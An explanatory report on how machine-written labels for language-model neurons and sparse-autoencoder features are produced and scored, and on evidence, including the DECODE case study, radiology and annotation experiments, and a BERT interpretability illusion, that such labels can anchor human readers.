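# How automatically generated labels for neurons and sparse-autoencoder features anchor the people who read them

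## How feature labels are made and what anchoring means

A feature label is a short description in ordinary language, such as "plural nouns" or "concealment", that researchers attach to one internal unit of a neural network. A large language model has far more units than people can inspect by hand, so another language model usually writes the labels. People then read them to find out what the first model is doing, and sometimes why it went wrong. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, describes these labels as practitioners' main interface for understanding, auditing, or steering a model (steering means raising or lowering a unit's activity to see how the output changes).

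For many readers, a label is also the first thing they learn about a unit. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people's later judgements can stay close to the first piece of information they receive, an effect called anchoring. A reader who starts with the label "concealment" may see concealment in every text that activates the unit and overlook whatever else the unit responds to. How likely this is depends on how the label was made and how readers use it.

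### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers. A neuron is one position in that list, and the number at that position is the neuron's activation. A neuron fires when its activation is above zero. The obvious way to learn what a neuron does is to collect the texts on which it fires and look for what they share.

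The texts that activate a neuron often have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few concepts are active at once.

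Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation that training can favor mixed neurons even without superposition. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally likely situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token correctly but splits its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favors the mixed neuron.

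A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes the list of activations $x$ at some layer and rebuilds it as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset, $d_i$ is the $i$-th direction, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it is active. Training penalises reconstruction errors and, in the original recipe, also penalises total activity, so that only a few of the $f_i$ are above zero on any token. Each item in the dictionary is a feature (OpenAI's papers call it a latent). Bricken and colleagues extracted 4,096 features from a layer with 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. Most of what follows applies to both neurons and features, and "unit" means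 either one.

Features tend to be easier to read than neurons, but they have gaps of their own. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B model that fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short". The SAE has a separate feature for "short", which also carries the information about the first letter. Because training rewards sparsity, the SAE uses that one feature instead of two, and the general feature does not fire. Nobody could guess this exception from the texts on which the general feature does fire.

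### Writing the label

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that most later work follows. The OpenAI researchers showed GPT-4 some texts with a neuron's activation at each token and asked for a short explanation of what the neuron fires on. OpenAI released the results for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to SAE features using openly available models, for about $200 per million labels.

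The first step is to run the model over a body of text and record when each unit fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text. In an SAE with 131,000 features for the Gemma 2 9B model, an average of 15% of the features in a layer never fired on that sample, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. On a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. A label therefore describes a unit's behaviour on one collection of texts, and a unit that responds to something rare in that collection will have little or no evidence behind its label.

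The next step is to choose examples, usually the top-activating ones, which are the texts on which the unit fires most strongly. This leaves out weak activations, which can differ in content. Paulo and colleagues show the effect on a feature that fires on "buffer" and related words. The labelling model described buffers as things that separate or protect when it was given the top examples. When given examples from the whole range of activation strengths, it wrote a broader label that included zones and cushions, film buffs and the television character Buffy. The broader label predicted firing better in tests, with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.93 against 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrower one.

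Leaving out weak activations can help. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, noted in a 2024 write-up that weak activations tend to have less to do with a feature's apparent meaning. Wide sampling can also hide a clear pattern. One feature fires on descriptions of food, often of leftovers. The mixed sample led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored barely above chance, while the label from top examples scored 0.89. Neither way of sampling is reliable for every unit, and a reader who sees only the label cannot tell which kind of error to expect.

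The explainer, the language model that writes the label, then reads the examples. In the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, it was Llama 3.1 70B, and it saw 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed. Its instructions called for a concise description, allowed it to ignore uninformative examples, and forbade lists of possible interpretations. These rules are sensible for producing readable labels, but they also cause minority meanings to be left out. If 36 of the 40 excerpts are about cooking and four are about chemistry, an explainer can follow every instruction and write "cooking". Some pipelines try to prevent this. Karne mentions PRISM, a 2025 system that writes several descriptions for each feature to catch polysemantic ones.

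Labels also lose their hedges at the same stage. A rule against listing alternatives keeps the explainer from writing "either this or that". A labelling prompt in *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) sets a preferred length of two to six words and bans loose wordings such as "xxx-related". The prompt also calls for a confidence rating, whose lowest grade means that the evidence is weak, sparse or contradictory and the label is tentative. But the rating is separate from the label, so when someone copies only a tentative label into a chart or a list of suspicious features, readers can't see that it was a guess.

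### Scoring the label

Nobody knows the true meaning of a unit, so researchers test a label by how well it predicts when the unit fires. A second language model, the scorer, uses the label to predict where the unit fires in some texts. Three versions of this test are widely used.

Simulation is the original scoring method, from Bills and colleagues. The scorer predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. By OpenAI's count, more than 1,000 of the GPT-2 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

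In detection, the scorer reads whole excerpts and judges whether each one makes the unit fire. Given a label about American football positions, it should pick out an excerpt about the Patriots' tight end and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. Fuzzing tests single tokens. The scorer sees excerpts with certain words marked, some correctly and some not, and judges whether the marks fall where the unit fires. The two scores can differ widely. Paulo and colleagues report a fuzzing score of 0.90 and a detection score of 0.43 for a label that reads roughly "verbs that link a subject to additional information". The scorer could recognise the right kind of word once it was marked, but the label didn't help it tell which sentences made the feature fire.

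A label can get a high simulation score even when it is much too broad. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Each GPT-2 neuron's score came from ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001", the test exposes the error only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If a share $p$ of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance of that is $1-(1-p)^5$, or about $5p$ when $p$ is small. When one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the label gets a perfect score more than 99% of the time. Gao and colleagues describe a real neuron that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the label "stop" scores well. They expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

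*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) raises a more general worry about having models grade models, which it calls a self-referential loop. One language model writes the explanation and another judges it, with no outside reference that could reveal an error both of them make.

### The dashboard

The label usually goes on a feature dashboard, a page of information about one unit. The largest public collection is Neuronpedia, an open-source platform by the engineer Johnny Lin. Its pages show the text examples that activate a unit most, the output words the unit promotes most, how often it fires, and a box where visitors can test their own text. The label and any scores appear next to the examples.

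A careful reader can check a label against this evidence, but the way people search can show them the label first. Neuronpedia holds more than 50 million units, and one of its two search methods matches the user's words against the text of the labels. Someone who searches for "deception" this way gets units whose labels resemble that word, and so has an interpretation of each unit before seeing any text on which it fires. The search also misses units that respond to deception but are labelled differently. The other method runs a text through the model and lists the units that fire most. This starts from the units' behaviour, but readers still need the labels to make sense of the list.

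### Precision and recall

Karne points out that a label makes an implicit prediction: a unit called "violent content" ought to fire on violent content, however someone phrases it. Taking that literally gives two measures of how good a label is. Precision is the share of the texts fitting the label on which the unit really fires. Recall is the share of the texts on which the unit fires that the label fits. Huang and colleagues define the two terms in this way. In symbols, if $E$ is the set of texts that fit the label and $A$ the set on which the unit fires, then

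$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|A|}$$

Someone still has to decide which texts belong to $E$, which is hard when the label is vague. Huang and colleagues note that even "years between 2000 and 2003" leaves unclear whether 2000 and 2003 count.

In an invented example, a unit fires on 200 of 10,000 text snippets. Its label fits 250 of the 10,000, including 120 of the 200 on which the unit fires.

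| | Unit fires | Unit silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 120 | 130 | 250 |
| Label does not fit | 80 | 9,670 | 9,750 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is 120/250, or 0.48. Recall is 120/200, or 0.60. The 80 snippets in the lower left are off-label activations, where the unit fires but the label doesn't explain why. These are the dangerous ones for someone trying to explain a model's failure, because the failure may be among them, and a reader who trusts the label will attribute it to the wrong concept.

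Plain accuracy is useless here because the label is right about 97.9% of the 10,000 snippets, while a label that fitted none of them would be right about 98%. Tests such as detection avoid this problem by using a balanced sample. Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 excerpts where it fires and 100 where it does not. But a balanced sample also distorts the score. A scorer that applied the example's label perfectly would get about 60 of the first hundred right and nearly 99 of the second, for a score of about 0.79. That is above the median of 0.74 that Paulo and colleagues report for detection in one of their standard set-ups, even though, across the 10,000 snippets, the label is wrong more often than right when it predicts firing. EleutherAI conceded more generally that counterexamples picked at random are a weak test of precision.

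Some of the papers use "precision" and "recall" the other way round. Chanin and colleagues ask how well a feature detects a concept, such as "begins with S", so for them precision is the share of firings that fit the concept. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) also treat the unit as the classifier in *FADE*, a toolkit for evaluating labels. On that convention, the example has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.48. The meaning of "sensitivity" also varies. Paulo and colleagues use it for a label's success in picking out the texts on which a feature fires, which is recall. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use it for the chance that a feature fires on new texts resembling its known examples, which is closer to precision. They explain that a page of top examples cannot reveal this because it shows only texts on which the feature fires, not similar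 texts on which it doesn't. The rest of this report treats the label as the prediction and the unit's firing as the fact being predicted.

### Anchoring

The term "anchoring" comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. People often estimate a quantity by adjusting an initial value, but they typically adjust too little, so different starting points lead to different answers. In their best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for those who started from 10 and 45% for those who started from 65. This happened even though everyone could see that the number was arbitrary, and paying people for accuracy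 did not reduce the effect.

People can also anchor on a starting point they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1, and the other saw the same numbers in rising order. The median guess was 2,250 for the first group and 512 for the second, while the correct answer is 40,320. Each group had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upward from the result, but by far too little. Hiding a feature's label may therefore not prevent anchoring, because a reader can still settle on an idea after two or three top examples and anchor on that.

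This research concerns numbers, while a label is a phrase, so it applies to labels only by analogy. The label is the starting point, the texts on which the unit fires are the evidence, and adjusting means widening, narrowing or replacing the concept. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) describes people as adjusting until they reach a plausible estimate. Someone given the label "plural nouns" might likewise adjust it only until it covers most of the examples on the screen. The analogy is fairly natural, but it isn't evidence that readers do this, and the experiments with wheels and products cannot show how strong the effect would be among specialists reading dashboards.

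Confirmation bias differs from anchoring, although the two often occur together. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) defines it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a belief one already has. Its examples include experiments in which people had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and tested the guess only with more successive even numbers. If the true rule was any three increasing numbers, every test came back positive, so the tests could not show that the guess was wrong.

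Anchoring and confirmation bias affect how people use a dashboard in different ways. Suppose two people open the page of a unit labeled "plural nouns". The first reads a fair sample of everything that activates the unit, including many texts without a plural, and still concludes "plural nouns, mostly". This is anchoring, because the reader saw the evidence but adjusted too little. The second types only plural nouns into the test box, which is confirmation bias in the search for evidence. Testing plurals would reveal the 130 snippets in the example where the label fits but the unit doesn't activate, but it could never reveal the 80 where the unit activates and the label doesn't fit. Better test cases would therefore help the second reader. The first has already seen enough evidence, and would need to form a view before seeing the label or have a rival label to compare it with.

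A label does harm only when it is wrong or incomplete and the reader fails to correct for it, for example by checking the raw activations. Anchoring on an accurate label does no harm and saves time, which is why labels exist. Faulty labels are easy to document. Huang and colleagues measured a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 for some of GPT-4's highest-scoring neuron labels. There is far less evidence that readers fail to correct for such labels. The main source is a case study by Kim and colleagues in which experts showed signs of anchoring, but it had only three participants.

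Scores for labels cannot fill that gap, even when people do the scoring. Paulo and colleagues had human raters judge how well 81 labels matched some 700 excerpts, and found that fuzzing scores agreed with the raters best, with a rank correlation of 0.69. But the raters had to read each label to judge it, so if a label can make an excerpt look like a better match than it is, it could have influenced them too. Testing for this effect requires an experiment that holds the evidence fixed and varies when the reader sees the label.

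## Three experts who read labels before or after the evidence

Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a program that lets interpretability researchers check machine-written labels before relying on them. They tried it out in a case study in which three experts sorted the features of one SAE. One expert read the labels before the examples and later reversed three judgments. The other two formed their own ideas from the examples first, and Kim and colleagues saw no such effect in them.

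### The sorting task

The SAE has 16,384 features and was trained on layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the experts had 20 texts on which it fires, five from each of four bands of activation strength. Three language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each generated a label. Each label had a fuzzing score, a detection score, and an embedding score, which measures whether the label is closer in meaning to texts on which the feature fires than to other texts.

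In place of a known correct answer, DECODE uses agreement among the three labels. It splits each label into phrases, groups the phrases that mean roughly the same thing, and shows one phrase to represent each group. A group's score is

$$S_k = \frac{m_k - 1}{2}\, w_k$$

where $m_k$ is the number of explainers with a phrase in the group and $w_k$ is the total weight of those phrases. Each explainer has a weight of 1 to divide among its phrases. The feature's overall consensus is the sum of the group scores divided by three. Suppose each label has two phrases, and the only thing they share is a phrase about absence. That group has $m_k = 3$ and $w_k = 1.5$, so it scores 1.5, and the overall consensus is 0.5. A phrase that only one explainer wrote scores zero, however accurate it is.

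The experts put features into five categories:

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Well-Explained | The labels capture the pattern that the examples share |
| Missed Syntax | The labels leave out a shared surface pattern, such as a prefix |
| Missed Context | The labels leave out a shared topic, domain or tone |
| Noisy Activation | The examples have no coherent pattern |
| Incoherent Splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary |

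The experts worked in three stages. In the first, they compared pairs of similar features to find arbitrary splits. In the second, they accepted a feature's labels or marked them as needing revision. In the third, they decided what was wrong with the labels they had marked, and could still accept them. Each expert made between 138 and 168 judgments in about two hours, and a classifier trained on those judgments sorted the remaining features.

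The interface's reading order is inconsistent. In the first stage, the best-scoring label appears above each feature's examples, to give users what the paper calls "an initial interpretive anchor". In the second, the examples come first, followed by the agreed phrases and then the scores. Kim and colleagues chose this order because they expected people who look for a pattern on their own to notice more of what the explainers missed. But everything is on the same screen, so users can still read the phrases first, as one of the experts, whom the paper calls P2, did.

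### Feature 10361

Feature 10361 fires on language about things that are absent. P2 read the agreed phrase "missing", searched the examples for it, found few matches and marked the labels as needing revision. In the third stage, P2 looked more closely and found the same idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict to Well-Explained. P2 reversed two more verdicts, on features 15101 and 5026, in the same way.

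P2 seems to have treated "missing" as a search term, and a text that reads "citation omitted" doesn't contain it. Anchoring on that word narrowed the search, and P2 rejected a good label. This is the opposite of seeing a label's concept in every text. It also shows how hard it is to decide which texts a label fits. The label's recall on these examples is low if "missing" covers only that word and its close relatives, but high if it covers anything left out or lacking.

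The display may have made things worse, because it used "missing" to stand for a whole group of phrases from different labels, and a single word is easier to take literally than a sentence. The fuzzing and detection scores for this feature were above chance, which should have counted in the labels' favour. In general, though, P1 disregarded the scores, P3 reported that they had little influence, and P2 consulted them but kept the initial judgment every time.

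Rejecting a good label can be a serious mistake when diagnosing a failure, because the discarded feature may be the one that explains the failure. The mistake is also easy to miss, since few people go back to features they have ruled out. P2 went back only because the third stage required it.

The same design made wrong rejections much easier to detect than wrong acceptances, because only rejected features went on to the third stage for another look. If P2 had read a label, imagined its concept in every example and wrongly accepted it, P2 would have had no occasion to reverse the verdict. The three reversals therefore show that anchoring can lead to wrong rejections, but they are not evidence that it leads to them more often than to wrong acceptances.

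The other experts read the examples first, but the labels still influenced them. On feature 582, P1 could find no pattern in the examples, so P1 borrowed the phrase "careful examination of records" from the labels, checked it against the examples, found several mismatches and rejected it. P2 had tested and rejected a phrase in much the same way. The main difference is that P1 had already looked for a pattern unaided, and so was using the phrase as a second hypothesis.

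Seeing a label first doesn't always mislead, either. In the first stage, P1 compared two features with labels displayed above their examples. One fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and the other only on "state". P1 noticed that the first feature seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state", which is an arbitrary boundary. Each label was accurate for its own feature, so P1 could find the problem only by comparing the examples.

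### Experts against scores

Kim and colleagues also compared the experts' results with a sorting based on scores alone, with no human reader. For this comparison, they drew up reference answers for the 233 features that at least one expert had put into a final category by hand.

The experts and the scores-only method differed most on features with no coherent pattern. The experts recognised between 67% and 87% of these features, while the scores-only method recognised 10% and classed 58% as Well-Explained. This is a strong argument for having people read the examples, though the comparison slightly disadvantages the scores-only method because it used DECODE's default cut-off. That cut-off accepts labels with an average score above 0.35, even though random guessing would score 0.5. A stricter cut-off would have let fewer incoherent features through but rejected more good labels.

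With good labels, the scores-only method did better, recovering 84% of the well-explained features while the experts recovered only 55% to 75%. All three experts' results therefore included many wrong rejections, whichever order they read in, and P2's mistake on feature 10361 was a common one. Not all of these mistakes were the experts' own, because the figures include features that the classifier sorted for them.

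Kim and colleagues report macro-F1 for the features that the experts judged by hand. This score combines precision and recall and weights every category equally. P1 scored 0.60, P2 scored 0.65 and P3 scored 0.63. So reading the labels first did not make P2 a worse judge overall, at least after P2 had corrected the three mistakes.

### How much three people can show

The experts chose their own reading order, so its effect can't be separated from other differences between them. P2 had three years of experience in interpretability and alignment, more than P1 or P3, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. Haste is more plausible, since P2 spent 45 seconds on each feature in the second stage, compared with 56 for P1. But P3 was nearly as quick, at 47.

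The finding that P1 and P3 were unaffected is also less certain than it sounds. All three experts accepted some labels in the third stage that had failed the second. Subtracting the other categories from the paper's totals gives about 13 such features for P1, 23 for P2 and 30 for P3. The classifier or the score cut-off had probably rejected many of these, so the expert was seeing them for the first time. Kim and colleagues attribute only three cases, all P2's, to anchoring, but the main text doesn't report how often P1 and P3 reversed their own decisions.

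To produce the reference answers, one of the paper's authors and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the 233 features separately, and the author then read the model's reasons before choosing the final answers. Those reasons could have swayed the author much as a label sways a reader, although the author did not see the experts' labels, which removes one source of bias. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the reference answers reflect the author's interpretation of the categories.

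The researchers chose a case study over a controlled experiment because the task requires specialists and the field is young. The case study is good evidence that an experienced reader can anchor on a feature label, but it can't establish how often this happens or that reading the examples first prevents it.

### Radiologists who saw the AI's findings early or late

An experiment in another field did control the order. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI tool gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the output and could revise. The researchers assigned the radiologists to groups and balanced the groups for experience.

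Radiologists who saw the AI's flag right away reported the flagged finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who gave a provisional diagnosis first. With so few participants, that gap alone is weak evidence (p = 0.07).

Comparing findings just below and just above the 60% cut-off gives a sharper test, because the AI scores them nearly the same but flags only those above it. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it. Those who diagnosed first reported 25% and 40%. This second group hardly ever changed an answer after seeing the output, so most of its rise must have some other cause, such as differences between the X-rays. The extra rise in the first group is therefore the better measure of the flag's influence. A regression estimated the jump at the cut-off to be 24 percentage points in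 the first group and 11 in the second, a statistically significant difference.

The effect was strongest for findings that were hard to read, on which radiologists tend to disagree. The two groups reported 73% and 64% of the flagged cases for these findings, while the gap for the rest was almost zero. The gap also nearly vanished for findings that were critical to the animal's health. The first result fits the DECODE study, in which the experts relied on the labels most when the examples were ambiguous. The second suggests that people are more careful when more is at stake, which might also apply to someone investigating a serious failure.

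Seeing the AI's output early helped radiologists when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On findings where radiologists usually agree, those who saw it immediately were correct 96% of the time when the AI was correct, compared with 94% for the other group. When the AI was wrong, they were correct 62% of the time, compared with 66%. Because the AI was usually right, the group that anchored more was slightly more accurate overall, at 91% compared with 90%. That difference was too small for the study to confirm.

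Earlier experiments had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Fogliato and two others that detected no anchoring and no difference in performance between the two orders. A 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that people made slightly better predictions if they recorded their own before seeing the advice. A 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that answering first made people rely less on wrong advice. All three studies tested laypeople, who may treat advice differently than specialists do.

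The radiologists had a fixed list of findings, and the AI only proposed a yes or no for each. Someone interpreting a feature has no such list, and the label supplies the concept to look for. That could make the label a stronger anchor than a flag on an X-ray, but nobody has measured whether it does.

### Annotators given pre-filled labels

Experiments on text annotation come closer in this respect, because a language model suggests a description and a person decides whether it fits. The largest effect of this kind comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), in which 410 crowdworkers tagged excerpts from community conversations, such as discussions in New York about vaccines. Only some of the workers saw tags suggested by a language model. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it.

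Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. All five people agreed with 8% of GPT-4's tags without suggestions and 38% when the tags were already highlighted. The suggestions saved no time but made people more confident. They would also have changed a researcher's conclusions about the conversations, because the tag "Basing decisions on data" applied to four excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them.

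These tasks have no single right answer, so the shift shows influence but doesn't prove that the annotators became less accurate. It also shows how human review can inflate a model's score. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when measured against the tags of people who worked unaided and 0.79 when measured against the tags of people who had seen its suggestions, although GPT-4's tags were the same in both cases.

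Human checks of neuron labels may have the same problem. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes perhaps the most common kind, in which raters see the inputs that activate a neuron most and judge whether the label fits them, and shows that this measures only recall. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) extends the check to inputs across the whole range of activations, which gives a fairer picture of the label. Neither kind of check tests whether the same rater would have described the inputs differently without a label.

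Wrong rejections like P2's also occur in annotation. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and participants had to say whether it was correct. They caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. In one table the AI's figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Everyone saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how people would have done unaided, and the rules may just have been hard. Still, mistakes in feature labels are usually about concepts, and participants caught conceptual mistakes less often.

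Beck and colleagues also made the first three suggestions all correct for some people and all wrong for others. This had no effect on how people treated the next seven, so a few bad labels at the start may not put a reader on guard. People's general attitude to AI mattered more, and sceptics missed fewer errors. Participants who had to correct each figure they rejected also rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones. Rejecting a feature label often creates similar work, because someone then has to think of a better one.

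In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) asked 18 machine-learning practitioners to find faults in a bird classifier, some of which the researchers had planted. For example, the classifier recognised one species of woodpecker by the cactus the bird was sitting on. The practitioners had highlighted images and short verbal descriptions of what the classifier was using. Two-thirds successfully identified bugs, but the researchers report that some misread the explanations and, through confirmation bias, settled on the wrong bug.

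No known controlled trial has studied feature labels the way these experiments studied X-rays and text. DECODE could support one with a small change, hiding the agreed phrases for a random half of the features until the expert had written down a pattern. Each expert would then read in both orders, so differences between experts would matter much less.

### The price of reading the evidence first

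Kim and colleagues recommend that programs like theirs enforce an "evidence-first workflow", in which people study the examples before they see any labels. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a similar workflow for text, in which annotators labelled what lines reveal about their speakers before seeing a language model's labels. The model's labels were still useful, because they included details that people had missed. For example, an Italian speaker complained that a dish didn't look vegetarian, and annotators had failed to mark this as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian.

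The radiologists' results are less encouraging. Those who diagnosed first changed only 70 of 10,560 judgments after seeing the AI's output. That was 5% of the cases in which they had disagreed with it, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. They may have anchored on their first answers. They also found the AI useful on only 17% of the images, against 36% in the other group. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so time does not explain these results. If feature readers behave the same way, seeing the label last will protect them from bad labels but also lead them to ignore good ones.

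Some features are also very hard to read without a label. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave five PhD students a tool that shows the texts on which a feature fires, without written labels. The students generally liked it, but the short excerpts sometimes left out the context they needed to work out the concept. Copying an excerpt into the tool's test box didn't always help, because a feature's activation can depend on words outside the excerpt. Showing whole documents would solve part of this problem but make reading slower. Even then, a careful reader can draw the wrong conclusion, because a unit's top-activating examples can suggest different meanings in different datasets.

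The largest obstacle is the number of features. At the pace of the DECODE experts in the second stage, one person would need between 205 and 254 hours to read all 16,384. Researchers therefore have to choose which features to open, and searching by label would reveal the label. They could instead list the features that fire most on the failure in question, as Neuronpedia allows, and keep the labels hidden until someone has read the examples.

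Another option is to show several possible labels at once, so that readers don't start from a single one. *HIVE*, by Kim, Meister and colleagues, tested this approach with explanations of image classifiers. When participants saw one prediction with its explanation, they found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. To reduce confirmation bias, the researchers then showed four predictions side by side, each with its own explanation. Participants picked the correct one only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Showing alternatives does not help much if the explanations contain too little information to tell them apart.

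A second reader could also catch mistakes like P2's. Each expert's full results had a macro-F1 between 0.37 and 0.41, and combining all three raised it to 0.62. Most of the gain came from replacing the classifier's guesses with human judgments. More than one expert had judged only 33 of the features. On those, majority voting changed 21 labels, for a net gain of nine correct ones. Kim and colleagues suggest sending only borderline features to more than one expert. Feature 10361 might not have been sent, since P2 had no obvious reason to think the first verdict was borderline.

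## The BERT neuron that seemed to mean something different in each dataset

A unit's top-activating examples can mislead readers even without a label. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe discovering this by accident while looking for meaningful neurons in BERT, a Google language model that turns text into lists of numbers instead of writing replies. Many neurons seemed to have clear meanings in the first dataset they used, but many of those meanings disappeared in a second.

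### Neuron 221

BERT's last layer has 768 neurons, so it produces 768 numbers for each token. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through the model and recorded the activations at a marker token that stands for the whole sentence. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For a given neuron, the researchers ranked the sentences by activation strength and read the top ten.

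On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to detect song titles. The sentences that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs, such as Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill". In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking something out, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Any of these patterns would make a reasonable label, but someone who saw only one would not guess the other two.

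To find out how common this was, the researchers judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set was chosen. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction (a mixture of all 768 neurons with random weights), and some were random sentences. The two annotators for each set counted any shared property as a pattern, whether a topic or just sentence length.

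| Ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Chosen at random | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions did as well as neurons, so a clear pattern in the top examples is no evidence that a neuron is a natural unit of meaning. People also see patterns easily, and at least one annotator found one in about half of the sets of random sentences. But the patterns in the top examples were stronger, covering 6.8 of the ten sentences on average for neurons, compared with 5.1 for random sentences.

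The patterns seldom carried over between datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. That average may be based on few neurons. The paper reports a total of 25, but its breakdown lists only five to eight per dataset, so the two annotators can't have judged all 25 in every dataset.

A second test, which needed no annotators, used 915 tokens that were common in all four datasets. The researchers sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether each token became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. In any single dataset, between 23% and 30% of the neuron–token pairs had a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% had one in all four, so fewer than one in ten of the trends in one dataset appeared in all of them. But if the trends in each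 dataset were unrelated, only about 0.5% of pairs would have one in all four, which is the product of the four rates. Some trends therefore seem to reflect the model itself, and they mostly involve everyday words such as "can", "is" and "that".

### Why the pattern changes

The 768 numbers for a sentence can be treated as a point in a space where each neuron is a direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a concept could appear in this space. A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. If mathematics is a global concept, moving along its direction from any starting point leads to more sentences about mathematics. A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but it works only in the region that one dataset occupies. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which they become more common. A label usually reads like a claim about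 a global concept, but top examples from one dataset can't show which of the three kinds the concept is.

The researchers then tested why the illusion arises. A simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's dataset from its 768 numbers, which showed that the datasets occupy different regions. The sentences furthest along a direction in one dataset are therefore often far from those furthest along it in another.

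That explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. BERT tends to put similar sentences close together, so ten sentences from the same neighbourhood will resemble one another whatever the neuron does. To test this, the researchers measured how much the similarities among the top sentences overlapped with the similarities between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for sets of sentences with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. They conclude that the patterns come mainly from these neighbourhoods. The difference is statistically significant overall (p = 0.0004), but both overlaps are tiny, so it seems safer to say only that neighbourhoods contribute.

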